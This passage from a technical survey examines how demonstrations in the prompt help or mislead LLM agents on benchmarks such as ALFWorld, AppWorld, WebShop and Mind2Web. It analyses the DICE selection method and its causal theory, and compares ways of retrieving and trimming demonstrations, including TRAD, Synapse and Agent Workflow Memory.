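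Verma and colleagues ran two further tests with GPT-3.5-Instruct. In the first, the demonstrations showed how to put one object somewhere, but the task required placing two. Success fell from 52% to 9%, although the agent only had to repeat the demonstrated procedure. The agent may have failed because the demonstrations lacked a plan for the second object, or because it followed a spurious cue and stopped after one object, as the demonstrations do. The success rate alone can't distinguish these explanations, but the agent's actions after placing the first object would.

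In the second test, the demonstrations showed how to heat an object and put it somewhere, but the task was only to put it somewhere, so this time they contained the whole procedure plus an unnecessary step. Success fell from 18% to 0%. Heating the object would not by itself make a placing task fail, but an agent that searches a bathroom for a microwave may run out of steps. If that happened, the demonstrations actively misled the agent. But the test set has only 24 placing tasks, and 18% of them is about four, so the drop could be chance.

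### A later test with a command list

An experiment by Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, comes closer to separating the effect of missing help from the effect of misleading text. Their prompt always lists the valid command forms, such as "go to [receptacle]", and they also tested the agent without demonstrations. The agent used Ministral 3-8B, a small open model. Before each task, a search program picked the most similar trajectories from a store of runs by a scripted expert.

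ALFWorld's task types were divided into two groups, and the demonstration store was sometimes restricted to one group. The table shows success rates with two demonstrations, averaged over three runs.

| Current task | No demonstrations (%) | Two from the other group (%) | Two from the same group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, cool, or put two objects (61 tasks) | 0 | 11.5 | 47.0 |
| Put one object, clean, or examine (73 tasks) | 8.2 | 39.7 | 47.3 |

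Mismatched demonstrations did more good than harm in both groups, with s_none − s_mis at −11.5 points for the first and −31.5 for the second. In the first group, the agent scored zero without demonstrations, so the test could not have detected any net harm. In the second, it could have detected only a small amount.

Matching demonstrations were still much better for heating, cooling and two-object tasks. With one, two or four mismatched demonstrations, the agent completed between 5% and 12% of these tasks, compared with 34% to 63% with matching ones. The agent had the command list throughout, so not knowing how to word commands can't explain the gap. It also seems to have needed an example of how to order the steps, which supports choosing demonstrations by their relevance to the current task.

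The benefit was uneven because the harder tasks contain the easier ones. Someone who heats a potato and puts it on a table has also shown how to put a potato on a table. Ferraz and colleagues found that such demonstrations helped with the easier tasks. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success on placing tasks, however, fell to zero after heating demonstrations. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models and prompts differed and the easier tasks also included cleaning and examining. Still, they show that an unnecessary step in a demonstration doesn't always do harm.

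These averages are net effects, so a mismatched demonstration may still have sent the agent to a wrong place now and then.

### The published version and newer models

The study appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in May 2025, after Bhambri and colleagues had presented a version at a NeurIPS workshop. Apart from the second GPT-4 run, the journal version's main addition is WebShop. No model scored above 10% on WebShop with any prompt, which leaves little room for an edit to lower the score. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that scores were low because their random sample of shopping requests matched the demonstration less well than the requests in Yao and colleagues' original study, where PaLM reached 40%. This is doubtful, because the original study also used a single demonstration for 500 different requests.

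The published version also reports that moving the thoughts to the start made the collapse less severe. With both demonstrations mismatched, GPT-3.5-Turbo then completed 10.4% of the household tasks instead of 1.6%. The match still mattered, since the model completed 46.6% with matching demonstrations in the same format.

No one seems to have repeated the full set of edits on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models may need less help with the chores, but many still have trouble with the command format. GPT-4o completed no ALFWorld tasks in the published study because it mixed explanations into its commands. An older version of GPT-3 had reached 78.4% with the original prompts, according to *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024), so a more capable model does not always do better here.

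*Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports more recent ReAct results. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, completed 96% of the tasks with one object to place and 41% of those with two. Gemini 2.5 Flash has no ReAct score because it kept getting stuck on invalid actions. Repeating Verma's edits on such models would require a list of commands in every prompt. Otherwise, it would again be unclear whether a model failed because it didn't know a command or because it followed a misleading example.

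## A causal model of demonstration noise and a method for choosing demonstrations

Matching demonstrations helped in nearly every household experiment, so an agent with a large store of trajectories needs a way to find the ones that match. DICE (Dynamic In-Context Example Selection for LLM Agents) reselects demonstrations before every action and needs no training. Wang, Wu and colleagues, who published it in July 2025, also offer a theory of why a badly chosen demonstration misleads an agent, and they argue that their selection rule is formally guaranteed to improve performance. The method did well in their tests, but the theory has serious gaps and the tests provide little evidence about demonstration noise.

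### The causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. The graph behind DICE has five variables:

- **TK**, the transferable knowledge, such as the procedure of searching, taking, carrying and placing
- **e_D**, the demonstration noise, such as the spraybottle and the layout of that bathroom
- **D**, the demonstration
- **H_t**, the history of the current run up to step t
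- **A_t**, the agent's next action

Arrows run from TK to both D and A_t, from e_D to D, and from H_t to A_t. General knowledge about chores shaped the recorded run and also determines what to do now, while the noise shaped only the recorded run. TK is therefore a common cause, or confounder, of the demonstration and the action. Confounders often cause trouble because they make two things correlate when neither affects the other. Here the correlation is useful because it lets the agent learn about the current task from a demonstration.

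D is a collider, which *Deconfounded Causality-aware Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Problem-Solving Improvement of LLMs* (2024) defines as a variable that two others both affect. Conditioning on a collider means looking only at cases where it has a certain value. As *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (2024) explains, this opens a previously closed path between the collider's causes. For example, suppose a car can fail to start because of a dead battery or an empty tank, and the two faults are unrelated across cars in general. Among cars that won't start, the faults are related, so a full tank makes a dead battery much more likely, because something must have caused the failure.

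An agent with D in its prompt conditions on D, which opens the path e_D → D ← TK → A_t. The noise e_D then becomes correlated with the action A_t, even though no arrow connects them. According to Wang, Wu and colleagues, this is how task-specific details create spurious dependencies.

The spraybottle demonstration begins its search at cabinet 1, perhaps because searching cabinets first is a good general rule, or perhaps because of some accident of that bathroom. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rule holds with a probability of 20%, that such an accident occurs with a probability of 30%, that the two are independent, and that either one is enough to produce a cabinet-first search. The chance of seeing a cabinet-first demonstration is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%, and once the agent has seen one, the probability of the general rule rises to 0.20 / 0.44 = 45%. That probability falls back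 to 20% if the agent then learns that the bathroom did have such an accident, and rises to 100% if it learns that there was none, so information about the old bathroom changes the best guess about where to search now.

### Mutual information and the selection rule

The selection rule in DICE uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ P(x,y) · log₂ [ P(x,y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ]

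The sum is over all pairs of values and is measured in bits. If X and Y are independent, P(x,y) equals P(x) · P(y), so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero. Suppose the right action is equally likely to be "clean" or "heat". A clue that always indicates the right action carries 1 bit of information about it, a clue that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, and a coin flip carries none.

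From the available demonstrations, DICE looks for the d that minimises

I(d;TK) − β · I(TK;A_t).

The first term penalizes everything that TK retains from the demonstration. The second rewards what TK reveals about the next action, weighted by β. Researchers call this trade-off an information bottleneck because it compresses the input to keep only what is useful for the prediction.

A toy example shows what the formula favours. Each demonstration contains only two details, its procedure (clean or heat) and its object (plate or cup). All four combinations are equally likely, and the correct action depends only on the procedure.

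| What TK retains | I(d;TK) | I(TK;A_t) | Total with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The object | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The procedure | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Keeping the procedure and dropping the object gives the lowest total, as it should, but this result depends on β. If β is below 1, retaining nothing gives the lowest total, because each useful bit adds more to the total than it subtracts.

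For the performance guarantee, Wang, Wu and colleagues borrow a theorem from Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*. The theorem is about a neural network that turns an input X into an internal representation Z and uses Z to predict Y. It limits the generalisation gap, which is the network's expected loss (its average error) on new data minus its loss on the n examples it was trained on. For a representation fixed in advance, the gap is at most on the order of

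√( (I(X;Z|Y) + 1) / n ).

I(X;Z|Y) is the information that Z carries about the input X once Y is known, so it measures superfluous detail. In DICE, X is the demonstration, Z is the transferable knowledge and Y is the next action, so a demonstration with less superfluous detail gives a tighter bound.

### What DICE computes

No one can calculate these quantities for a real agent. That would require the joint probabilities of all possible demonstrations and actions, and TK is not something that anyone observes. DICE uses a stand-in. A small language model writes a summary of each stored demonstration and another of the agent's current state. The program represents each summary as a vector (a list of numbers) and compares the vectors by cosine similarity:

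cos(u,v) = (u · v) / (|u| · |v|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The demonstrations most similar to the current state go into the prompt, the agent acts, and the process repeats with a summary of the new state.

The usual argument for replacing mutual information with similarity comes from contrastive predictive coding, a training method that Wang, Wu and colleagues cite. If a score reliably picks out each item's true partner from many wrong ones, the partners must carry information about each other, and the scores give a lower bound on how much. But this bound applies to an average over many pairs, and it can be very loose when the score has not been trained for this purpose.

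As a small example of selection, suppose that each summary is represented by a vector of three numbers, which measure how much of it is about searching, cleaning and bathrooms. (Real vectors have hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings.) The task is to clean a soapbar and put it in a cabinet. Demonstration A, in which the agent puts a spraybottle on a toilet, has the vector (0.8, 0, 0.6). Demonstration B, in which the agent washes a lettuce and puts it in a fridge, has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0).

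| Current state | Vector | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soapbar not yet found | (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.97 | 0.66 | A |
| Soapbar in hand, still dirty | (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) | 0.27 | 0.82 | B |
| The same state, but the summary dwells on the bathroom | (0.1, 0.5, 0.8) | 0.59 | 0.48 | A |

For the first entry, the products sum to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.94. The current vector has a length of 0.96 and A has a length of 1, so the similarity is 0.94 / 0.96, or about 0.97.

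The first two rows show why it helps to choose the demonstration again at every step. The spraybottle demonstration is a good guide to searching a bathroom but has no command for cleaning, so the lettuce demonstration replaces it when the agent needs one. In the third row, the agent gets the wrong demonstration because both summaries mention bathrooms. Cosine similarity lacks the original rule's penalty for superfluous detail, so a shared room raises the score just as a shared procedure does. Whether DICE filters out noise therefore depends entirely on what the small model leaves out of its summaries.

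When each demonstration is scored separately, the top few may also all be relevant but still not cover everything the task requires. Gupta and colleagues point out this problem for selection methods in general, and it means that choosing demonstrations jointly can be better. For example, if a task involves heating two potatoes, the three closest matches might all show how to heat one.

### Gaps in the theory

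The graph has no arrow from D to A_t, although the language model reads D before it acts. The graph therefore implies that editing the noise can never change the action. Causal researchers write P(Y | do(X)) for the probability of Y when someone sets X deliberately rather than just observing it. Comparing D with D′, where one irrelevant detail differs, is a deliberate change to e_D, and in this graph P(A_t | do(e_D)) = P(A_t). By the test used so far, the model would then have no spurious cues. But models changed their answers when Chua and Evans moved a black square in a prompt. The graph makes better sense if A_t stands for the correct action, which doesn't depend on a spraybottle in the demonstration. To describe what a model actually does, the graph needs an arrow from D to A_t. With that arrow, the explanation of a spurious cue is simply that the model reads the irrelevant detail and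 acts on it, and no collider is required.

Conditioning on a collider also doesn't mislead an ideal reasoner. In the cabinet example, such a reasoner gives the general rule a probability of 45%, which is right on average because 45% of cabinet-first demonstrations reflect the rule. People go wrong with colliders when they read the correlation as cause and effect. For example, a mechanic who sees only broken-down cars might conclude that full tanks drain batteries. An agent only has to predict which action is best, and more evidence never makes an ideal reasoner's predictions worse on average. If the spraybottle misleads a model, the model has weighed the evidence wrongly, perhaps by copying it, and the graph doesn't describe this error. The graph also can't account for details that are visible in the text, because fixing D also fixes the word "spraybottle", and something that doesn't vary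 can't correlate with anything.

The derivation of the rule has a flaw as well. The information that TK carries about d and A_t together can be split in two ways:

I(TK;d) + I(TK;A_t|d) = I(TK;A_t) + I(TK;d|A_t)

Rearranging gives

I(d;TK) − I(TK;A_t) = I(d;TK|A_t) − I(TK;A_t|d).

With β = 1, the left side is the selection rule, and I(d;TK|A_t) is the superfluous information in the theorem. The two are equal only if the last term is zero, meaning that TK adds no information about the action beyond what the demonstration provides. The term is zero in the setting of Kawaguchi and colleagues, where the network computes Z from X alone. It is generally nonzero in the DICE graph, where TK affects the action directly.

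Suppose TK is "clean" or "heat" with equal probability, the action always follows it, and the demonstration shows the right one 90% of the time. The rule then gives 0.53 − 1 = −0.47 bits, but the superfluous information is zero because the action alone reveals TK. Superfluous information is a mutual information, which is never negative, so the rule can't be measuring it here.

A bigger problem is that the graph and the rule need two different meanings of TK. In the graph, TK is a common cause, so I(TK;A_t) is the same whichever demonstration the agent receives. Choosing d can then change only the first term, and the total is lowest for a demonstration that reveals nothing about TK, which is the opposite of what a demonstration should do. The rule makes sense only if TK is something extracted from the demonstration, like the summaries that DICE computes, but a summary of a demonstration is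 not one of its causes.

Even a correct derivation would not guarantee better performance. The theorem limits the gap between two losses, not the size of either loss. A representation that retains nothing has no superfluous information, so its limit is very tight, but the network can then only guess. A tighter limit also does not guarantee a smaller gap. Kawaguchi and colleagues are more careful about their result, describing control of the bottleneck as one way to reduce the gap but not a necessary one. Their main theorem, for networks that learn the representation from the same data, also needs a second term for how much the learned encoder depends on those data. A counterexample had disproved an earlier conjecture that lacked such a term. DICE trains nothing, so it is unclear what n or the training loss would refer to when an agent picks a demonstration for one step.

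None of this counts against the method itself, since choosing demonstrations that resemble the current situation is a reasonable idea without any theorem.

### Results with GPT-3.5

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested DICE with gpt-3.5-turbo on three benchmarks. They compared it to ReAct with randomly chosen demonstrations and to two older selection methods, KATE and EPR, both designed for tasks with a single answer. According to *Effective In-Context Example Selection through Data Compression* (2024), KATE needs no training and picks the stored examples whose inputs are nearest to the current input, while EPR uses a trained model to choose among candidates found by a simple search.

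In the table, ALFWorld and WebShop show success rates. HotpotQA shows the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer.

| Selection method | HotpotQA | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (ReAct) | 32.1 | 57.5 | 28.0 |
| KATE, once per task | 34.7 | 58.2 | 30.5 |
| EPR, once per task | 36.5 | 60.3 | 30.1 |
| DICE, once per task | 36.3 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| DICE, at every step | 41.4 | 67.9 | 35.0 |

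The 10.4-point gain on ALFWorld is 14 more tasks out of 134. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, this is about 1.8 standard errors, which would be weak evidence alone. The gain on WebShop, 35 more requests out of 500, is about 2.4 standard errors. Scores improved on all three benchmarks, so DICE probably helps this model.

More than half of the gain on each benchmark came from choosing demonstrations again at every step. When DICE chose only once per task, it did slightly better than EPR on ALFWorld and WebShop and slightly worse on HotpotQA. DICE still has a practical advantage, because EPR needs training and DICE doesn't. But these similar results give little support to the idea that DICE isolates transferable knowledge better than older methods do. The comparison also doesn't test KATE or EPR choosing at every step, which is an important control because plain nearest-neighbour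 search might have gained just as much from being repeated.

DICE helped stronger agents less on WebShop. Reflexion, which has the agent critique a failed attempt before trying again, improved from 35.0% to 38.2%. LATS, which explores a tree of possible actions, improved from 38.0% to 39.5%. That is a difference of seven or eight requests, which could easily be due to chance. On ALFWorld, Reflexion gained more, rising from 74.6% to 82.1%. The gain varied by task type, with success rising from 58.1% to 71.0% on cleaning tasks but staying at 90.5% on cooling tasks.

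### Less noise or more help

As in the household experiments, a better-matched demonstration probably has fewer misleading details and also gives the agent more of the help it needs. Wang, Wu and colleagues did not test changing only the misleading details while keeping the procedure the same, so all of DICE's gains could come from the additional help.

Their further analyses, all on HotpotQA, don't settle the matter either. Agents answered more questions correctly when their demonstrations had a higher average similarity score, but this may be because questions with close matches in the store are of a more common and easier kind. Three demonstrations chosen by DICE worked about as well as six random ones, a useful result that fits both explanations.

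In another test, the researchers removed every demonstration with a similarity score of 0.5 or more. DICE's lead over random selection grew, and they suggest that DICE can extract transferable knowledge even from poor demonstrations. The larger lead may have a simpler explanation. In a pool with a few passable demonstrations and many useless ones, random selection mostly returns useless ones, while selecting by any reasonable measure of similarity still returns the best of those left.

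The paper also prints two pairs of runs. In one pair, the agents had to find the middle name of an entrepreneur who appears in the book *The Unwinding*. Both found a page that begins with the name "Peter Andreas Thiel". The agent with DICE answered "Andreas", while the one without it searched the page for "middle name", found nothing, and gave up. It may have copied that search from a demonstration, or it may have overlooked the name for some other reason. Readers can't check because the printed runs don't include the demonstrations.

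A better test would compare demonstrations chosen by DICE with demonstrations chosen at random, each in its original form and in a version edited so that the names and room layouts match the current task more closely. If noise is the main problem, the edited random demonstrations should do almost as well as those from DICE, whereas the edits should make little difference if the main problem is that random demonstrations lack useful information.

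### Choosing again at every step

*TRAD* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2024) used cosine similarity to choose demonstrations at every step over a year before Wang, Wu and colleagues' 2025 paper, which doesn't cite it. *TRAD* compared thoughts instead of summaries. A language model first wrote a thought for every step of every stored trajectory. During a task, the agent wrote a thought about its current state, and the program looked for stored steps with similar thoughts.

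Zhou, Wen and colleagues chose this design because two tasks can have similar instructions but need entirely different solutions, so comparing instructions alone can select a misleading demonstration. They also argued that most steps in a trajectory are irrelevant to the current decision, and that language models easily copy whatever they have just read. On ALFWorld, TRAD succeeded on 96.8% of tasks, compared with 93.8% for the best method that retrieved whole trajectories. The difference was largest on two-object tasks (98.0% against 86.3%). But TRAD also shortened the demonstrations to the matching steps and their neighbours, so the improvement doesn't come from step-by-step selection alone.

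Ferraz and colleagues isolated the effect of choosing demonstrations repeatedly by keeping the store, model and number of demonstrations the same and retrieving either once per task or before every action. The table shows how many points the success rate on ALFWorld changed when the small Ministral model received new demonstrations at every step instead of once per task. The harder tasks are heating, cooling and placing two objects, and the easier ones are placing one object, cleaning and examining.

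| Current tasks | Demonstrations available | One in prompt | Two in prompt | Four in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Easier tasks only | +1.8 | +10.3 | +8.7 |
| Easier | Harder tasks only | +3.2 | −0.5 | +2.7 |
| Easier | Both | +3.1 | +4.1 | +7.1 |
| Harder | Harder tasks only | +6.0 | +1.1 | +2.7 |
| Harder | Easier tasks only | −1.1 | −4.9 | +2.2 |
| Harder | Both | +0.1 | +0.3 | −9.3 |

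Retrieving at every step always helped when the store contained only the same group of tasks. With the mixed store, it helped on easier tasks but made no difference or worsened results on harder ones. With two demonstrations from the mixed store, it raised the success rate across all tasks from 51.0% to 53.4%, a much smaller gain than the 6.7 points DICE got from the same change. Ferraz and colleagues compared the text of the unfinished run with complete trajectories, while DICE compares summaries, which may make it easier to find a relevant match halfway through a task.

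Ferraz and colleagues suggest that the losses may come from what they call context churn, in which the agent's earlier actions stay in the prompt but the demonstrations that guided them disappear. For example, an agent may begin a search in the order one demonstration suggested, then have to continue it with a different demonstration as its guide. Ferraz and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. On ScienceWorld, the effect with four demonstrations ranged from a loss of 24.3 points to a gain of 26.3, depending on the store and the tasks.

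Agents that learn to use changing material seem to benefit more reliably. *SLEA-RL* (2026) trains an agent by reinforcement learning while it retrieves short strategies and warnings from earlier runs. On WebShop, the agent had a success rate of 76.3% when it retrieved them at every step and 72.0% when it retrieved them once per task. On ALFWorld, tasks that involve a lamp gained the most, at 11.1 points. The retrieved strategies and warnings are lessons rather than demonstrations, so they contain fewer details of the original task.

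Selecting demonstrations at every step takes more computation than selecting them once. In the design that *JEF-Hinter* (2025) describes for web agents, each step takes one model call to summarise the situation and retrieve hints, and another to choose the action. Retrieving once at the start avoids the extra calls. Replacing demonstrations near the top of a prompt also makes the model process the whole prompt again instead of reusing most of its computation from the previous step.

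Finer matching can also be less reliable in some environments. *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves similar tasks and similar intermediate stages. The agent uses both in ALFWorld and WebShop, but it retrieves only similar tasks in TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, because recipes vary so much between tasks. Two crafting situations can look nearly the same but need different ingredients, so a high similarity score can lead the agent to the wrong recipe.

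Another approach is to predict success directly instead of treating similarity as a sign of usefulness. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this for text classification in *Easier to Judge than to Find*. They run many trials with random demonstrations, record which ones lead to correct answers, and train small models to predict whether a set will work for a given input. The system then draws random sets until it finds one predicted to work or the budget runs out. It was up to 3.4% more accurate than strong trained selection methods. In principle, a model trained this way could learn that sharing a cleaning step with the task matters and sharing a bathroom doesn't. But a classification trial takes a single answer, while an ALFWorld trial can take 50 actions, and a failed run doesn't show which of those actions the demonstration affected.

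## Web and app agents: when demonstrations help and which parts to show

AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday errands, provides some of the strongest evidence that demonstrations help agents. Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-4o in the ReAct format on 168 AppWorld tasks, with and without demonstrations. The table also gives the share of tasks solved in repeated runs and the share of task groups solved completely, where each group contains three variants of a task.

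| Demonstrations in the prompt | Success rate (%) | Solved in repeated runs (%) | All three variants solved (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 22.0 | 15.2 | 21.9 |
| One fixed, written by hand | 50.6 | 40.5 | 30.4 | 14.6 |
| One random | 58.9 | 43.5 | 37.5 | 14.8 |
| One, from the most similar task | 64.0 | 57.1 | 44.6 | 13.4 |
| Two random | 58.9 | 45.8 | 33.9 | 13.8 |
| Two, ranked separately | 64.9 | 59.5 | 50.0 | 12.2 |
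| Two, chosen as a set | 65.8 | 61.3 | 53.6 | 11.5 |

In the paper's introduction, the most similar trajectory beats the fixed one by 16 points, but in the results the gap is 13.4. The 16 probably comes from the fixed trajectory's gain over no demonstration, which was 15.5.

Most of the 29-point gain from the most similar trajectory did not depend on similarity. A random trajectory added 23.8 points, and choosing the most similar one added only 5.1 more. With 168 tasks, a single success rate near 60% has a standard error of about 3.8 points, so the 5.1-point difference is weak evidence on its own that similarity helps. Similarity improved reliability more clearly, raising the share of tasks solved in repeated runs from 43.5% to 57.1%.

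A demonstration of an unrelated task can help because AppWorld tasks share many steps. In one demonstration, the agent counts Spotify playlists. It starts by listing the app's functions and ends by marking the task complete, and almost any other task needs both steps.

Unlike Yao's household prompt, the one from Gupta and colleagues also identifies details the agent should ignore. They warn the agent that email addresses, access tokens and variables from the example no longer work. They add that the functions are unchanged, so the agent doesn't need to look up those already shown in the example. They did not test the agent without this warning, so its effect is unknown.

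### Building a store and choosing from it

AppWorld has training tasks with automatic tests, but no agent trajectories for them. Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4o generate the trajectories in rounds. In each round, the agent attempted every task it had not yet solved, using a similar solved task as a demonstration. Runs that passed the tests became available as demonstrations for the remaining tasks. This produced trajectories for 141 of 147 tasks.

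The tests check only the answer and the final state of the apps, so a run with unnecessary steps can pass and become a demonstration with those steps included. Even so, random trajectories from this store worked better than the hand-written demonstration, which Gupta and colleagues describe as simplified. That demonstration may have left out steps the agent needed to see.

To choose two demonstrations as a set, the program scores how well they cover the new task together. Leaving out optional word weights, the score is

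score(x, S) = (1/n) · Σ_i max_{s in S, j} sim(x_i, s_j).

Here x_i is the i-th of the n words in the new task, s_j is the j-th word in the description of a stored task s, and S is the set of chosen demonstrations. Each word of the new task counts with its best match anywhere in the set. Suppose the task is to email a Spotify playlist to a roommate, and the best matches for its four main words are as follows (the numbers are invented):

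| Stored task | Spotify | playlist | email | roommate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

Ranking the tasks separately selects A and B, which both show how to use Spotify. Together they still score only 0.55 because neither covers the email, while A and C score 0.9 as a set. Choosing tasks as a set helped only slightly in AppWorld. The success rate rose from 64.9% to 65.8%, and the agent completed two more of the 56 groups.

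A second trajectory raises the average cost of a task by 40%. Snippets cost much less. After the agent writes a thought, the program looks for up to two stored steps with similar thoughts. It adds each one, with the step that followed it, to the end of the prompt and removes them after the agent's next decision.

Gupta and colleagues report that snippets generally helped, but not when added to the best pair of trajectories. The success rate stayed at 65.8% on the standard tasks and went from 38.7% to 38.2% on 417 harder ones, which involve apps that don't appear in any stored trajectory. The best pair still did better on the harder tasks than the fixed trajectory, which scored 33.6%, so some of its benefit carried over to unfamiliar apps.

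Another way to shorten demonstrations is to divide each task into subtasks and show a trajectory for each subtask. More of these trajectories fit in the prompt, but the agent that used them did worse than the ordinary ReAct agent. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the subtask agent planned poorly because it had to divide the task before taking any action.

### What unrelated demonstrations teach

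*BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a demonstration needs to match its own instruction. Its method produces demonstrations without human help. A language model explores a website or a set of tools, then writes an instruction describing what it did. An agent tries to follow that instruction, and the cycle repeats until a separately prompted language model judges that the instruction and trajectory match.

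The shuffling test used questions that an agent answers by calling tools such as databases and calculators. For each question, Murty and colleagues retrieved demonstrations with similar instructions, then swapped the instructions among the demonstrations so that they no longer matched the trajectories.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.9 |
| Random | 38.0 |
| Retrieved, with instructions shuffled | 41.4 |
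| Retrieved, with correct instructions | 42.2 |

Murty and colleagues conclude that part of the benefit comes simply from showing the agent valid actions. Shuffled demonstrations scored only half a point higher than no demonstrations, which is weak support. The drop in failed commands is more convincing. With BAGEL's demonstrations, the average number of failed commands per task fell from 1.3 to 0.1 for picking a date on a web page, and from 3.0 to 0.6 for booking a flight.

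Valid actions may help only if they are relevant to the task. The shuffled trajectories still came from questions like the current one, so they probably used suitable tools. Random demonstrations often would not, and they caused a net drop of 2.9 points in accuracy. But in AppWorld, where tasks share many steps, random demonstrations helped a lot.

The link between instruction and trajectory also matters more than the shuffling test suggests. When Murty and colleagues removed demonstrations whose trajectories did not achieve their instructions, performance on ten web exercises improved by 7 points. They also found that all their flight-booking demonstrations happened to use dates in December, while the test dates were spread more evenly. They don't report whether the agent favoured December, so it is unclear whether this pattern acted as a spurious cue.

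More recent models also benefit from demonstrations whose content differs from the task. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families on Mind2Web, a collection of human browsing sessions on real websites. At each step, the agent has to choose the right page element, such as a button or text field, and the right action. The models got more steps right with randomly chosen demonstrations from other websites than with none, and the gain grew with the number of demonstrations.

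An experiment with an artificial puzzle suggests one reason is that demonstrations help the model use information it already has. The model reads a list of fruits visited on a random walk through a hidden grid, then has to name the fruit two places to the right of a given fruit. Demonstrations helped even though their grids had the fruits in different positions. Matsutani and colleagues could recover the current grid from the model's activations equally well with and without demonstrations. But erasing this information, compared with erasing a random part of the activations, hurt performance more when the prompt contained demonstrations.

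So the model seems to work out the grid in either case, and the demonstrations help it use the grid to answer. Something similar may happen with web pages, but the researchers examined the activations only for the puzzle. They also note that shortcuts, such as ruling out candidate answers, contribute to the gain.

### Three ways to cut down a web demonstration

A web page can contain thousands of elements, most of them irrelevant to the task, so even a short browsing session makes a very long demonstration. Several systems shorten these demonstrations. *Synapse* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) filters the page content. TRAD (Zhou and colleagues), which matches steps by their thoughts, shows only a few steps of each trajectory. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) replaces specific values with named placeholders.

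The table shows what each method might do to one step of an online purchase. The example of replacing "dry cat food" comes from Wang and colleagues, and the other details are invented.

| Version | What the agent reads |
|---|---|
| Full recording | Task: buy dry cat food and have it delivered. Page: the complete code, with hundreds of elements. Action: type "dry cat food" into element 143. |
| Synapse | The same task and action. Page: a few elements, including search box 143. |
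| TRAD | Thought: I need to find the product, so I should type its name into the search box. The same action, followed by the next two steps. |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Routine: search for a product. Page: a search box is shown. Action: type {product-name} into {search-box-id}. |

### Filtering the page

For Mind2Web, Synapse uses a small pretrained model that ranks page elements by relevance. MindAct, an earlier agent, kept the top 50, while Synapse keeps five for the current page and three for each earlier page. With so few elements kept, only 53% of the filtered pages still contain the element the agent has to choose, down from 86%.

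With GPT-3.5, the agent's average step success rate across Mind2Web's three test sets nevertheless rose from 17.4% to 23.0%. Assuming the agent can succeed only when the right element is visible, it succeeded on about 43% of the pages where it was visible, compared with 20% before. However, Zheng and colleagues also replaced MindAct's multiple-choice questions with direct answers, so the shorter pages may not explain the whole improvement.

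Showing complete trajectories of filtered pages raised the average to 26.0%, and retrieving similar trajectories instead of using a fixed selection raised it to 27.1%. Retrieval added 1.4 points on new tasks from familiar websites and 1.5 on new websites, but only 0.2 on websites from new domains. Zheng and colleagues suggest that demonstrations from unrelated domains influenced the model on the new domains.

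Filtering changes how much of the page the agent sees, but it leaves the product names and actions in the demonstration. Details that remain after filtering can still mislead the agent.

### Keeping a few steps

Zhou and colleagues give an example of such a detail in an agent that uses Synapse. The agent had to look up the pollutants of New York City, and the correct next action was to type "New York" into a text box. Synapse retrieved three trajectories that involved New York, but in two of them the user had selected the city by clicking a link or button. The agent failed to type the name. TRAD retrieved steps in which the user typed into a box, and its agent got the step right. This is only one case, but it shows how a shared name can lead to retrieving a demonstration of the wrong action.

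Single retrieved steps gave the agent too little context. In Zhou and colleagues' test with GPT-3.5 on Mind2Web, using only these steps gave a step success rate of 24.5%, below the 26.6% for Synapse. TRAD therefore adds neighbouring steps and numbers them by their distance from the retrieved one. It also shows the agent a few of the latest steps in its own run, so that the current situation has the same form as the demonstrations. The full method reached 28.0%.

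Including two later steps and no earlier ones worked best, and adding more steps did not help. Zhou and colleagues think later steps are more useful because the retrieved thoughts already contain much of the history. They note that each additional step can make up for an imperfect match but also brings in irrelevant material.

TRAD's use at an insurance company shows how much the neighbouring steps can matter. Zhou and colleagues collected 100 expert trajectories and tested the agents on 20 new tasks for each of four websites.

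| Demonstrations | Tasks completed, all four websites (%) | Tasks completed, fourth website (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random steps from random trajectories | 65.0 | 35 |
| Random steps from similar trajectories | 61.3 | 35 |
| Steps with similar thoughts | 72.5 | 40 |
| Full TRAD, with neighbouring steps | 92.5 | 100 |

On the fourth website, where tasks involved filling in forms, adding context raised the number of completed tasks from 8 of 20 to all 20. Steps from similar trajectories were no better than steps from random ones, so matching the task is not enough if the step itself is irrelevant.

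### Replacing values with placeholders

Agent Workflow Memory uses a language model to extract short, reusable routines, such as searching for a product, from one or more past runs. The model describes each routine and replaces specific values with placeholders. Each step contains a summary of the page, the reasoning and an action written as code. Because they include actions, these routines are closer to demonstrations than the general lessons that some agents draw from past runs are.

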